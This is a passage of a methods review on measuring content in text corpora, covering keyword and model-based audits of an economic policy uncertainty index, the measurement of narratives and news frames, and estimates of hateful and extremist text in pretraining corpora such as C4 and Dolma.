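and scaled both to a mean of 100. The second factor is the same in both, and a program counted it. When that factor rises, both series tend to rise, whatever the students thought of the articles. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison includes the computer's choice of economy and uncertainty articles.

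This shared factor accounts for much of the index's movement. The researchers report averages from a larger newspaper archive for eight periods between 1985 and 2013, one set for articles with economy and uncertainty terms and another for those that also have a policy term. The two sets correlate at 0.92. The quarterly figure may differ because these averages cover long periods, but even a policy list that picked half the articles at random could have scored well in the audit. The audit therefore mainly tests the policy terms, and the 0.86 correlation overstates how well they did.

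*Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (Keith et al., 2020) tests the keyword rule more directly, comparing it with the audit labels article by article.

| Articles from | Precision | Recall | Relevant articles per 100 hits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1985–2007 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 94 |
| 2007–2012 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 88 |

The rule misjudges about a third of articles, but it can still give a useful series because the false hits and the missed articles nearly balance. More importantly for an index, that balance hardly changed between the two periods, so a comparison of them would be off by about 6%. This error is small beside the index's movements. In the larger archive, the index averaged 71 in the mid-2000s and 132 in the crisis of 2008–2009.

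### Articles the audit could not find

These recall figures apply only to articles with the economy and uncertainty terms, since the students read no others. As in the STAIRS experiment, they are therefore upper limits on the true recall. Keith and colleagues give the example "It remains unclear whether the government will implement new incentives for small business hiring". This sentence expresses the kind of doubt that the index is meant to measure, but it contains neither "uncertain" nor "uncertainty". An article that expressed doubt only in such words could not have entered the audit.

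In a million articles, about 5,000 would contain both kinds of term. If 42% of those are relevant, as in the audit, there are 2,100, and the rule finds about 1,450 of them. If 1% of the other 995,000 articles discuss policy uncertainty in different words, the rule misses another 9,950, and recall drops from 69% to 12%. The 1% is invented, and nobody can work out the real figure from the audit. The index could still track changes well at 12% recall, but nobody could use it to estimate how many articles discuss policy uncertainty.

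The index had no large peak during the partial US government shutdowns of 1995–1996, although Baker and colleagues found more than 8,000 articles about them. Under 2% of those articles mentioned uncertainty. They conclude that political turmoil doesn't always raise economic policy uncertainty by their measure. That may well be right, but reporters could also have described the uncertainty in other words, and someone would have to read a sample of the articles to find out.

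### Disagreement among readers

The human labels have limits too. Keith and colleagues found that only 16% of the articles in the released audit data had more than one reader. When two people read the same article, they agreed 80% of the time, and their agreement adjusted for chance was 0.60.

Ten new readers labelled 37 of the articles again to test whether carelessness or the articles themselves had caused the original readers' disagreement. New and old labels matched 70% of the time for articles on which the original readers had agreed, and 50% for those on which they had split. The sample is small and the new readers had much shorter instructions, but the result suggests that some of the articles are ambiguous. One is an opinion piece by a businessman who wants the US government to let AT&T buy T-Mobile. People rarely argue for a decision that is already certain, but he never says that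 the outcome is in doubt. Two of the five new readers who labelled the piece marked it as relevant.

Keith and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the audit labels and ran it on *New York Times* articles from 1990 to 2006. Its monthly series correlated at only 0.38 with the keyword series from the same newspaper, which they consider worrying for the index. The classifier may be partly responsible. Its training articles all contained economy and uncertainty terms, and about half were relevant, whereas the articles it was run on covered every subject. Counting the articles it marked relevant gave a prevalence near 20%, averaging its probabilities gave about 40%, and a method that corrects for the mix of articles in training gave 2%. The keyword rule gives at most 0.5% across the ten papers.

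The classifier's series had a correlation of 0.26 with the VIX. The paper gives both 0.15 and 0.37 for the *New York Times* keyword series, so these correlations don't show which series is better. The official index, which uses ten newspapers, reached 0.57, so relying on a single newspaper probably weakened both series.

### Language models on the same articles

Later researchers used the audit to test language models. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, trained models on the students' labels. Trust (2026), in *Beyond Keywords*, also gave five open models instructions based on the audit guide, without training them on labels. The table shows how often each method matched the students' labels.

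| Method | Tested by | Same answer as the students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords, articles from 2007–2012 | Keith and colleagues | 70% |
| Keywords, articles from 1900–2012 | Hartley | about 60% |
| Five models with instructions only | Trust | 42–71% |
| The five models' answers, best combination | Trust | 75% |
| BERT, a small model, trained on the labels | Trust | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on the labels | Hartley | 78% |
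| A second student | Keith and colleagues | 80% |

The methods were tested on different selections of articles, so differences of a few points mean little. Answering "not relevant" every time would have been right for 59% of Trust's articles, and the weakest of the five models did worse than that. These were small models that ran on the available hardware and were much less capable than the best models of 2026, so a current model might do much better with the same instructions. But no model can be expected to match one student's labels much more often than a second student does, and the best trained models are already close to that limit.

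Training improved recall most. In Hartley's tests, the keywords found 45% of the relevant articles and the best model found 82%. The 45% is lower than the 69% that Keith and colleagues report, probably because Hartley's tests included older articles. Baker and colleagues added "tariff", "war", "business", "industry" and other terms for the index before 1985, so even for newspapers, one keyword list does not work for a whole century. The model also made more mistakes on articles that students were unsure about, misjudging 37% of them compared with 18% of those students had felt certain about. The keyword rule did badly on both, misjudging 42% and 38%.

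Hartley then compared monthly series for 2006–2012, a period the models had not seen in training. The keyword series correlated with the human one at 0.24, and the models' series at 0.70 to 0.78. The 0.24 and the original 0.86 measure different things. The test had 818 articles, or about ten a month, so much of the monthly movement came from which articles happened to be in the sample. The comparison therefore largely repeats the test on single articles. It also appears to leave out the shared factor that raised the original correlation.

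Hartley's model-based index matches human readers better than the published keyword index does, but it also measures something different. A 10% rise in the keyword index for 1900–1950 went with stock returns about 0.3% lower in the same month. With Hartley's index, the relationship disappeared. It came back when the index included only articles with a negative tone, about one in eight of those the model had flagged. Hartley attributes this to the keywords selecting articles with a more alarmed tone, while the model also includes routine reports on policy. The two indexes draw on different newspaper archives, which may explain part of the difference.

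The researcher also has to choose a threshold, the probability above which the model counts an article. Among the negative articles, raising it from 0.40 to 0.90 cut the frequency of military terms by 59% and of terms for foreign nations by 70%, and the link with stock returns disappeared again. So a researcher who replaces the keywords with a model still has to decide what belongs in the index.

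### What a web corpus lacks

The index's subject and sources made keyword counting easier. Economists and financial journalists use the word "uncertainty" when they write about it, and in the economic pages of a newspaper they mostly mean it literally. An article could also use the word to report that uncertainty has ended, but only 5% of the articles that students marked relevant were mainly about a decline in uncertainty. On the web, "economy" may refer to fuel or airline seats, "regulation" to genes, and "uncertainty" to quantum physics. Even within news, the GDELT Project's *A Simple Narrative Measure Of Economic Uncertainty And Economic Policy Uncertainty* required "economy" or "economic" to appear twice in an article to reduce false hits. It applied the method to 177 million articles in 65 languages.

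Scaling the counts also requires knowing who published each text, when, and how much else they published that month. Baker and colleagues have a daily version of the index that covers around 1,500 newspapers, but they prefer the ten papers for long-term trends because newspapers enter and leave the larger archive. Sources change far more in a web crawl, many pages have no reliable date, and the mix of genres can shift as it did in Google Books. Most ideas also have no outside measure like the VIX to compare with the counts.

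Many questions about a pretraining corpus are about how often something appears in it. With only one corpus and no earlier period to compare it with, the error from documents the keywords miss doesn't cancel out.

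## Narratives and news frames spread across a text

A newspaper article can express doubt about the economy in one sentence, but a narrative, meaning a sequence of connected events involving agents, usually takes several. People can also retell a narrative without repeating any of the wording. Some economists have still tried to trace narratives by counting phrases. Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, an address to the American Economic Association, argued that popular stories can help cause recessions because people act on them when deciding whether to spend, hire or invest.

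### Counting a story by its name

His example is the Laffer curve, which relates a government's revenue to its tax rate. A rate of 0% raises nothing, and so does a rate of 100% if people stop working when the state takes everything they earn. Revenue peaks somewhere in between, so a government whose rate is above that point could collect more by cutting taxes. The economist Arthur Laffer reputedly drew the curve on a restaurant napkin in 1974, at a dinner with Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld. The journalist Jude Wanniski, who was also there, published the story in 1978.

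Shiller plotted how often "Laffer Curve" appeared each year in newspapers and in Google Books. The share of newspaper articles with the phrase peaked in 1981, fell for many years and rose somewhat after 2000. In books, use of the phrase peaked in 1983 and then slowly declined.

He compares these curves with a model of epidemics. Of a fixed population, S people have not yet heard the story, I people are spreading it, and the rest have stopped. If c is the rate at which the story catches on and r the rate at which people lose interest, then

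change in I = c × S × I − r × I

In Shiller's example there are 100 people, c is 0.005, r is 0.05, and one person starts the story. The number of spreaders grows as long as more than 10 people (r/c) haven't heard it, and then falls. This gives a hump like the one in the newspaper counts, but so would a tax bill that Congress debates for three years and then passes. A falling count doesn't show that the story has lost its influence either, because, as Shiller notes, people can stop passing on an idea and still act on it.

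In later slides hosted by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Shiller suggests modeling several stories that spread together. His example from the 1890s combines labor unrest, the politician William Jennings Bryan and bimetallism, the proposal to base money on both gold and silver. Counting any one of those phrases would cover only part of what people were talking about.

### The story without its name, and the name without the story

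Shiller describes several cases in which people told a story without using its name. Adam Smith wrote in the eighteenth century that a tax can discourage work, and in the 1920s Andrew Mellon, the US Treasury Secretary, successfully argued for lower income taxes on similar grounds. A search for "Laffer curve" finds neither of them. This is an error if the researcher wants to count the argument about taxes, which people had been making for two centuries, but not if the researcher wants to count the story of the dinner, which nobody could have told before 1974.

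The phrase "Great Depression" appears more often in the newspapers of 2009 than in those of the 1930s. Shiller warns that people living through the Depression had not settled on that name, although they told stories about it using words such as "breadline". A chart of the phrase's frequency would wrongly show little interest in the Depression while it was happening.

Shiller's example from 1920–21 is even harder to search for, because the story never acquired a name. He thinks that many Americans put off buying things because they expected prices to fall back to their 1913 level, before the First World War, and that this helped cause the depression. Newspapers seldom told that story outright, but they implied it thousands of times by reporting that the price of one thing or another had returned to its 1913 or 1914 level. Shiller pieced the story together from writing of the time, and it is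 hard to think of a search phrase that would have found those reports.

Searches also often count texts that use a phrase without telling or supporting the narrative associated with it. A teacher might ask students in an exam to draw the Laffer curve for a tax on cigarettes, without mentioning the dinner or any politician. Economists who thought that tax rates were nowhere near the peak had to use the phrase to say so, and their objections raised the count too. A name can also move from one event to another. Otto Eckstein called the recession of 1974–75 the "Great Recession" in the title of a 1978 book, and the stock market analyst Joseph Granville used the same name in the early 1980s. The name caught on only after the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

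Shiller defends the method on narrow grounds. He calls the Laffer curve an arbitrary choice, but easy to search for because the name seems to "connect well to a single narrative". He accepts that words change meaning over time and that counts are a limited way to measure stories. He suggests that research assistants could read the texts and classify them under explicit instructions until computers understand stories as well as people do. He doesn't think economists should ignore a possible cause of recessions just because it is hard to measure.

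This defense is reasonable for the Laffer chart, which shows fairly well when the name was in fashion, but it works less well for a general study of economic narratives. Researchers who choose narratives that are easy to search for will mostly study those with memorable names, and will miss ones like the expected return to 1913 prices.

### Who does what to whom

A program can also look for relationships instead of names. Ash, Gauthier and Widmer (2021), in *RELATIO*, describe software that extracts who does what to whom from each sentence. They tested it on speeches in the US Congress from 1994 to 2015. Their example sentence is "Millions of Americans lost their unemployment benefits", which the program handles as follows:

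1. It labels the parts of the sentence by their role. "Millions of Americans" is the agent, "lost" is the verb, and "their unemployment benefits" is the patient, the thing that the action affects.
2. It reduces words to their basic forms, removes numbers, punctuation and very common words, and discards any agent or patient that is still longer than four words.
3. It checks the agent and the patient for the 1,000 names that are most frequent in the speeches. "Millions of Americans" contains one of them, so it becomes "american".
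4. It turns the remaining phrases into vectors and sorts them into 1,000 clusters of similar phrases. "Unemployment benefits" goes into the same cluster as "unemployment checks".
5. It puts the verb into its basic form, "lose". If the sentence had said "did not lose", the verb would become "not-lose".

The result is a triple, **american → lose → unemployment benefits**. The program should produce the same triple from "Many Americans were losing their much-needed unemployment checks", which a search for the original wording would miss. The program also distinguishes "Terrorists threaten American troops" from "American troops threaten terrorists", which contains the same words.

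Ash and colleagues kept only triples that had all three parts and occurred at least 50 times, and removed those about parliamentary procedure. This reduced 17.3 million sentences to 1,638 triples, few enough for a person to read in several minutes. The triples also seem to contain information that a list of topics lacks. A classifier given only the people and things a speaker had mentioned identified the speaker's party 74% of the time, while one given the triples did so 81% of the time. The test included only 244 speakers, so the true difference could be smaller.

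Ash and colleagues suggest that such triples could improve on the keywords in the economic policy uncertainty index by separating uncertainty that comes from policy from uncertainty that comes from the economy.

### What the triples lose

Some of the most frequent triples are hardly stories. The third most common is "citizen abide law", with 420 occurrences, many of which must come from the stock phrase "law-abiding citizens". Others combine different points of view. "People lose job" includes a speaker who said that people "shouldn't have to lose their jobs" to pay for a fund. "Government run healthcare" includes one who quoted "government-run health care" to ask what opponents meant by it. The program identified the relationship correctly in both cases, but a triple does not record the speaker's attitude to it.

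The program also separately counts stories that belong together, such as "people lose job" (606 occurrences), "american lose job" (448) and "worker lose job" (355). It doesn't group verbs with similar meanings either. Ash and colleagues tried clustering verbs, but the program often put opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" in the same cluster.

Nouns can have the same problem. With too few clusters, "tax cut" and "tax hike" often end up in the same cluster. "Tax cuts raise revenue" and "tax hikes raise revenue" would then become the same triple, although the first is the unusual claim that made the Laffer curve famous and the second is what most people would expect.

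The program misses several kinds of sentence altogether. "Millions of Americans suffer" has no patient, so it can't form a complete triple. If a speaker then says "they lost them in March", the program doesn't work out who "they" are or what "them" refers to. It also makes more mistakes on complicated sentences. Ash and colleagues found some evidence that Democrats used slightly more complex language than Republicans, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the program fails more often on one party's sentences, comparisons between the parties will be biased.

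A single triple is only one event or claim. Ash and colleagues join triples into longer chains, so that "taxes fund hospitals" and "hospitals save lives" become taxes → hospitals → lives. When both triples come from one sentence, the speaker probably meant to connect them. But the network combines triples from all the speeches, so a chain may join one senator's claim that taxes fund hospitals to another's claim, ten years later, that hospitals save lives. The chain would then represent an argument that neither senator had made.

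### Frames in news articles

A frame, the selection and emphasis that present an issue as a certain kind of problem, can be even more spread out than a story. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, had people label the frames in thousands of articles from 13 American newspapers about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. They used 15 broad categories, which Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, had developed for use with any political issue:

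- economics, capacity and resources, quality of life
- morality, fairness and equality, cultural identity
- legality, crime and punishment, security and defense
- health and safety, policy evaluation, politics
- public opinion, foreign relations and reputation, other

Nineteen undergraduates coded the articles. In each article, they marked every passage that suggested one of the categories and chose a primary frame for the whole article. From the second stage of the project, at least two coders worked independently on nearly every article.

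Coders' average agreement, adjusted for chance, was only 0.08 to 0.23 on where passages began and ended and which categories they belonged to. This strict measure drops even when two coders mark the same idea but start a few words apart, and the instructions said little about where to start. Agreement on the primary frame was much higher and improved with training.

When coders disagreed about the primary frame in the last stage, they met to discuss it. To test this procedure, Card and colleagues gave the disputed articles from three sets of 100 to a second pair of coders, and the two pairs' final choices agreed at 0.78. That figure is somewhat inflated because the second pair could see what the first coders had chosen, and because articles on which the first coders had agreed from the start counted as agreement without the second pair judging them.

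Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the articles. In one example, two coders marked the same passages of a 2006 *Denver Post* editorial about immigration as economic. But they disagreed about its opening paragraph, which said that critics of illegal immigration could make good arguments for stricter policies. One coder labelled it as policy evaluation and the other as public opinion. Both labels seem defensible, since the paragraph is about what some people think of a policy. Card and colleagues treat many such differences as valid readings and keep them in the data.

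Coders also differed in how many passages they marked. One marked an average of 3.4 per article and another marked 10.0, so a count of marked passages depends partly on the coder as well as on the prevalence of the frame.

The frame categories are also broad. An article that says immigrants create jobs and one that says they burden public services can both have an economic frame. A count of economic frames would show that newspapers treated immigration as an economic issue, but not whether they presented it as a benefit or a burden.

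### A frame that no sentence contains

In this invented example, two reporters cover the same council meeting. Every sentence in both versions is true.

| Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- |
| The council voted on Tuesday to open a hostel for homeless people in the old library on Mill Street. | The council voted on Tuesday to open a hostel for homeless people in the old library on Mill Street. |
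| The library is 200 yards from a primary school. | The nearest hostel is 20 miles away and has been full since October. |
| Police answered 31 calls to Mill Street last year. | The clinic on Mill Street treated nine people for frostbite last winter. |
| Anna Holt, who lives opposite, has ordered a second lock for her front door. | Sam Reed, a doctor at the clinic, now keeps a box of gloves in the waiting room. |

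Version A presents the hostel as a danger to the neighborhood, and version B presents it as a response to an emergency. Yet nobody in version A calls homeless people dangerous. The sentence about the school could come from an article about parking, and the one about the lock from an article about burglaries. The police figure is for a year when the hostel didn't exist. Readers connect these facts because the reporter put them next to each other.

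A search for "danger", "threat" or "crime" would find nothing in version A. A search for "police" would return version A, along with every other article that mentions the police. RELATIO might extract "police answer call" and "resident order lock", but neither triple mentions the hostel. A human coder could easily choose crime or security as the primary frame of version A but have trouble deciding which passage to mark.

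The choice of sources matters too. Version A includes a worried neighbor and version B includes a doctor, but neither reporter spoke to anyone who might sleep in the hostel.

Suppose the police also said that Mill Street's 31 calls were the fewest of any street in the town center. Version A would be much less alarming if that comparison came right after the figure. If it came in the last paragraph, many readers would already have formed an impression of the street, and some would have stopped reading. Card and colleagues' coders might have missed it there, because they read only about the first 225 words of each article.

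Finding an omission requires more than one document. If the reporter left out the comparison, even a careful reader of the whole article couldn't tell without checking it against other coverage of the vote or the police figures.

### How story-like is web text?

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, measured narrative in Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of 3 trillion tokens. They didn't sort texts into stories and non-stories. They rated short passages on 11 dimensions:

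| Element | Dimensions |
| --- | --- |
| Agency | A character's perspective, emotions, thoughts and change of condition; conflict |
| Setting | Concrete language, time, place, sensory detail |
| Events | Whether events follow one another in time, and whether one causes or enables another |

The agency and setting dimensions use a scale from 1 to 5. A passage gets a 1 for perspective if it describes everything from outside, and a 5 if every detail comes through one character's experience.

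People first labelled about 400 three-sentence passages. The language model Gemma then labelled 25,000 passages, and the researchers used its labels to train two much smaller models, together called NarraBERT. These scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents, which make up the dataset NarraDolma.

On 200 held-out passages, NarraBERT's agreement with human labels averaged 0.68 across the agency and setting dimensions, ranging from 0.52 for sensory detail to 0.78 for a character's perspective. People agreed with each other at 0.75 on agency and 0.69 on setting, so the small models came close to human agreement. But one of the researchers supplied most of the human labels, and other readers might label the passages differently.

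The scores show differences that a search for "once upon a time" would miss. Posts from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, scored high on perspective and conflict and lower on time. Wikipedia showed the reverse. Still, a document's source is a weak guide to its scores. On average, scores within a single source varied 96% as much as scores across the whole dataset, and scores for Reddit posts varied more than those across the whole dataset. A developer who added Reddit posts to a training corpus to get more stories would also get a lot of other text.

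Johnson and colleagues point out that their dataset can't show what share of Dolma is narrative. To get plenty of stories to study, they took about three-quarters of the passages from those an earlier classifier had rated as probably narrative. They also left out computer code, mathematics and scientific papers.

The scores also don't identify the story. An invented passage might read, "I heard the lock click. My brother had taken the keys. I beat on the door until my hands bled." Replacing "my brother" with "the robot" would probably barely change the scores, but someone counting stories about AI would want only the robot version.

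Johnson and colleagues score a whole document by averaging the scores of its passages. A story whose conflict scores run 1, 3, 5 has the same average as one whose scores run 5, 3, 1, so the average can't distinguish a story in which a quarrel breaks out from one in which people make peace. The dataset has an average of between three and four passages per document, or about 11 sentences, which may cover all of a forum post but only a tiny part of a novel.

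### How much text to judge at a time

Cutting a text into passages can remove the story even if every passage is labelled correctly. Suppose a document of 90 sentences is cut into 30 passages of three sentences each. In one passage a man promises to look after his friend's savings, and in another, much later, he spends them on a boat. A reader who gets three passages at random has a 10% chance of seeing the promise. The chance of seeing both events is about 0.7%, because only 28 of the 4,060 possible sets of three passages include both.

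Giving each of the 30 passages to a different reader wouldn't solve the problem. One would see a promise and another would see a man buying a boat, but none would recognize the betrayal from a single passage.

The prevalence also depends on the unit of text being counted. Suppose that 100 such documents contain 3,000 passages, and that 10 of the documents tell a story of betrayal, each with one passage for the promise and one for the boat. The story then appears in 10% of documents but in at most 20 passages, or 0.7%. If a passage has to contain the whole betrayal to count, the prevalence is zero. A figure for a story's prevalence therefore means little unless the researcher says how much text each reader or model judged at once.

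Judging whole documents takes more work, and one label for a long document can be too crude. Even in shortened news articles, Card and colleagues' coders found two to four frames on average. A novel may contain a betrayal, a rescue and a courtroom drama, so a reader would need to record several stories and roughly how much of the book each takes up.

A person or a language model could read a very long text in order and list its events, noting who each "he" or "they" refers to. A second reader could then judge the story from the list. The list would lose tone and might present a joke as a plain event, so researchers would have to compare some of these judgements with those of people who had read the full text.

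Identifying frames that depend on omissions requires a set of articles about the same event, and a word search can help collect them. Card and colleagues used keywords to collect their articles before anyone labelled a frame. For the invented council vote, a search for "Mill Street" near "hostel" would probably find most of the local coverage, since reporters have to say where the hostel is.

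## Hateful and extremist writing in training corpora

Developers have used word lists both to search training corpora and to delete text from them. The developers of C4, a corpus of English web pages from April 2019, tried to remove hateful, obscene and sexual text by discarding every page that contained any word on a blocklist. The list began as a way to keep bad words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

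*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) and 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430. One match was enough to remove a page, and a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

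A program sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the documents were in largely sexual clusters, and other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list clearly removed a lot of harmless writing, although 31% isn't a measure of its precision, because it also targeted hateful text. It was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. When the researchers read a sample of removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, and several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

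The losses also depended on dialect. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These figures are rough because a program inferred each document's dialect, but the gap is large. Some listed words can be insulting or friendly, depending on who uses them. Dodge and colleagues advised against blocklists, partly for this reason and partly because people can write hateful things without using any listed word.

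### Two measures of toxic text

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured toxic language in ten corpora with both a term list and a classifier. The term list counted a document if it contained at least one offensive term. The classifier, trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, judged each sentence and counted a document if at least one sentence was toxic.

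| Corpus | Median document length in tokens | Toxic documents: term list | Toxic documents: classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 227 | 0.01% | 5.75% |
| The Pile | 361 | 7.67% | 8.27% |
| RedPajama | 514 | 7.88% | 10.3% |
| OpenWebText | 634 | 13.8% | 16.47% |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 4,582 | 17.0% | 9.56% |

The term list found almost nothing in C4 because C4 had already been filtered with a similar blocklist. Offensive terms unrelated to minorities occur 47 times in C4 and about 85 million times in The Pile. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have detected subtler toxic language that the blocklist had missed. The classifier may also have flagged text that isn't toxic, and the two percentages don't show how often.

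A collection of academic papers is the most toxic corpus in the table when toxicity is measured by the share of documents the term list flags. The papers' length probably explains much of this. Suppose a method wrongly flags one harmless sentence in 1,000. It will then flag about 1% of harmless web pages with ten sentences and 18% of harmless papers with 200. The papers look much better than OpenWebText when terms are counted by token. They contain about 135 offensive terms unrelated to minorities per million tokens, while OpenWebText contains 458.

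A study that classifies short passages tends to give a lower figure. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes the training of the model Gopher, reports that a classifier rated 0.8% of passages of up to 100 tokens as more likely toxic than not. This figure is not directly comparable with those in the table, because the corpus and classifier also differed. The classifier also gave computer code raised toxicity scores, possibly because it was not designed for code.

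### Hostility without hostile words

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) studies implicit hate speech, which it defines as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender. One of its examples is the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans". Taken literally, this is a joke about a company's recruitment, but coming from a hate group, it implied that Disney hired only foreigners, meaning people who weren't white. Another tweet said it was no coincidence that the best places to live were mostly white, implying that other people make a place worse. An article about house prices could contain all the same words without that hostility.

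Lexical search can also miss coded terms. If the members of a forum agree to call a minority "the tourists", outsiders wouldn't think to search for that name, as with "air truck" in the lawyers' files, and the members can change it once moderators notice.

ElSherief and colleagues collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups. They selected tweets on subjects typical of each ideology, then removed any that a classifier had labelled offensive or that contained a word from either of two public lists of swear words and hate terms. Crowd workers read about 19,000 of the remaining tweets and labelled 4,909 as implicitly hateful and 933 as explicitly hateful. A search with those two lists would find none of these 5,842 tweets. The researchers had already removed much of the explicit hate, so the counts don't show that implicit hate is five times as common as explicit hate.

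Readers often disagreed too. All three workers gave the same label to only 45.6% of the tweets, and trained assistants later decided that about 15% of the tweets labelled as implicit hate were not hateful.

Replacing the list with a classifier may not help much if researchers used a list to find the classifier's training examples. In two earlier datasets collected by searching for offensive terms, 70% and 74% of the hateful posts contained swear words, compared with 3.2% in the *Latent Hatred* dataset. A classifier trained on the earlier datasets could score well by recognizing swear words alone.

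### Extremist texts in a random sample

Estimating how common such writing is in a corpus requires a sample that no word list has selected. Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, took 200,000 random documents from Dolma and looked for extremist speech. Their sampling follows an earlier study of political content, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Both used reservoir sampling, which works as follows for a sample of 200,000:

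1. The program keeps the first 200,000 documents.
2. When it reaches document number k, it keeps that document with probability 200,000/k.
3. Each newly kept document replaces a random one from the current sample.

At the end, every document has had the same chance of selection. The program reads the corpus only once and doesn't need its size beforehand.

Nikolaev and Mattheis then gave four language models the documents and three definitions of extremism. The British government's definition concerns ideologies of violence, hatred or intolerance that aim to destroy other people's rights or overturn democracy. The researcher J.M. Berger defines extremism as the belief that one's own group can succeed or survive only through hostile action against another. Another researcher, Alex Schmid, lists typical traits, such as fanaticism and a preference for violence over persuasion. In a separate run,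 the models judged whether a document met any of the three definitions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, rechecked every flagged document. The table gives the number of flagged documents, with the number that passed the recheck in brackets.

| Model | Berger | Schmid | British government | Any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 587 (225) | 1,262 (280) |
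| Qwen 2.5 72B | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 519 (221) | 986 (274) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 315 (195) | 526 (241) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 195 (150) | 390 (217) |

For the same documents, the first count ranged from 195 to 1,356 depending on the model and the definition. Llama flagged more documents under Berger's definition alone than under all three together, which would be impossible if it applied them consistently. After the recheck, the counts ranged only from 150 to 286. This narrower range is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4o mini made the final decision every time, so its errors affect all the rechecked counts.

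Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of the texts that Gemma had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

| Expert's judgement | Texts |
| --- | --- |
| Extremist (nine right-wing, one left-wing) | 10 |
| Hate speech without an extremist narrative | 6 |
| News about extremism or terrorism | 4 |
| Violent or highly partisan, but not extremist | 4 |
| Unclear without knowledge of local politics | 4 |
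| Presents extreme ideas as mainstream | 1 |
| Harmless | 1 |

The definition affected what the models found. Of the ten texts flagged under the British definition, five were extremist and none were plain hate speech, while those flagged under Berger's definition included two extremist texts and four of hate speech. A word search would also return false hits like the four news reports, since an article about a terrorist attack shares much of its vocabulary with writing that supports one.

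About half of the 30 texts were extremist or hateful. If the same proportion holds for the roughly 200 confirmed documents, the sample contains about 100 such texts, or one in every 2,000 documents. Dolma has about 5 billion documents, excluding computer code, so the same rate would give 2.5 million extremist or hateful ones. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that there are hundreds of thousands even if this estimate is ten times too high.

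The estimate of one half is also uncertain. With 16 out of 30, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%, or 70 to 140 such documents in the sample. Only one person read the texts, and Nikolaev and Mattheis discuss how hard some were to classify. The allowance for a tenfold error easily covers these problems, so the claim of hundreds of thousands is much safer than the rate of one in 2,000.

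None of the 30 texts contained jihadist extremism. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that strict regulation may have kept it off the sites that supplied the corpus. Its absence could also be due to chance. If a tenth of Dolma's extremist texts were jihadist, a random sample of ten of them would include none 35% of the time.

A list of extremist websites wouldn't have replaced reading the texts. Each text that Mattheis judged extremist or hateful came from a different site, and some of those sites were ordinary message boards where the extremist writing was in the comments.

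### What the rejected documents could contain

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because the models may have rejected some extremist documents. They "concede defeat" on counting these because rechecking every rejected document would take too long, and they expected a small random sample to contain too few extremist texts for a good estimate.

A calculation supports them. Suppose readers check 10,000 rejected documents at random and find nothing extremist. If a share p of all the rejected documents is extremist, the chance of this result is

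(1 − p)^10,000

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.0003. At the usual 95% confidence level, the readers can therefore rule out a rate above three extremist documents per 10,000, but not a lower one. The nearly 200,000 rejected documents could still include up to about 60 extremist ones.

The models found roughly 200. If all of those were correct, 60 misses would put recall at 77%. If only 100 were correct, as the expert's reading suggests, recall could be as low as 63%. To bring the possible misses down to ten, the readers would have to check 60,000 documents without finding a miss. At a minute each, that would take 1,000 hours.

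Small samples can mislead even without a classifier. *BeanCounter* (2024), which describes a corpus of business documents, warns that random sampling could omit highly toxic text and make a corpus look cleaner than it is. If one document in 2,000 is highly toxic, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none 61% of the time. Averaging over many such samples would give the right rate, but a researcher usually has only one.

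Sampling likely cases more heavily can reduce the amount of reading needed. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest does this to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Items with more views and a higher risk score from a model are more likely to enter the daily sample, but every item in the day's pool has some chance of selection. Pinterest then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a one-in-100 chance counts as 100 items. Blair and Maron also searched where missed documents were most likely to be, but their recall estimates left out the rest of the lawyers' file.

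In an invented example, a model has rejected 200,000 documents, giving 10,000 a fairly high risk score and the other 190,000 a low one. Readers check 2,000 of the high-scoring documents and find six extremist ones, so there are about 30 in that group. They check 1,900 of the low-scoring documents and find none, but by the same calculation as before, there could still be about 300 among the 190,000. The method saves work only if the model gives most of the extremist documents it missed fairly high scores. A model that can't recognize implicit hate will probably give it a low score.

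### Correcting for false alarms

False alarms also matter more when the content is rare. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless documents will flag about 200 harmless documents in a sample of 200,000, which is the same number that Nikolaev and Mattheis had left after the recheck.

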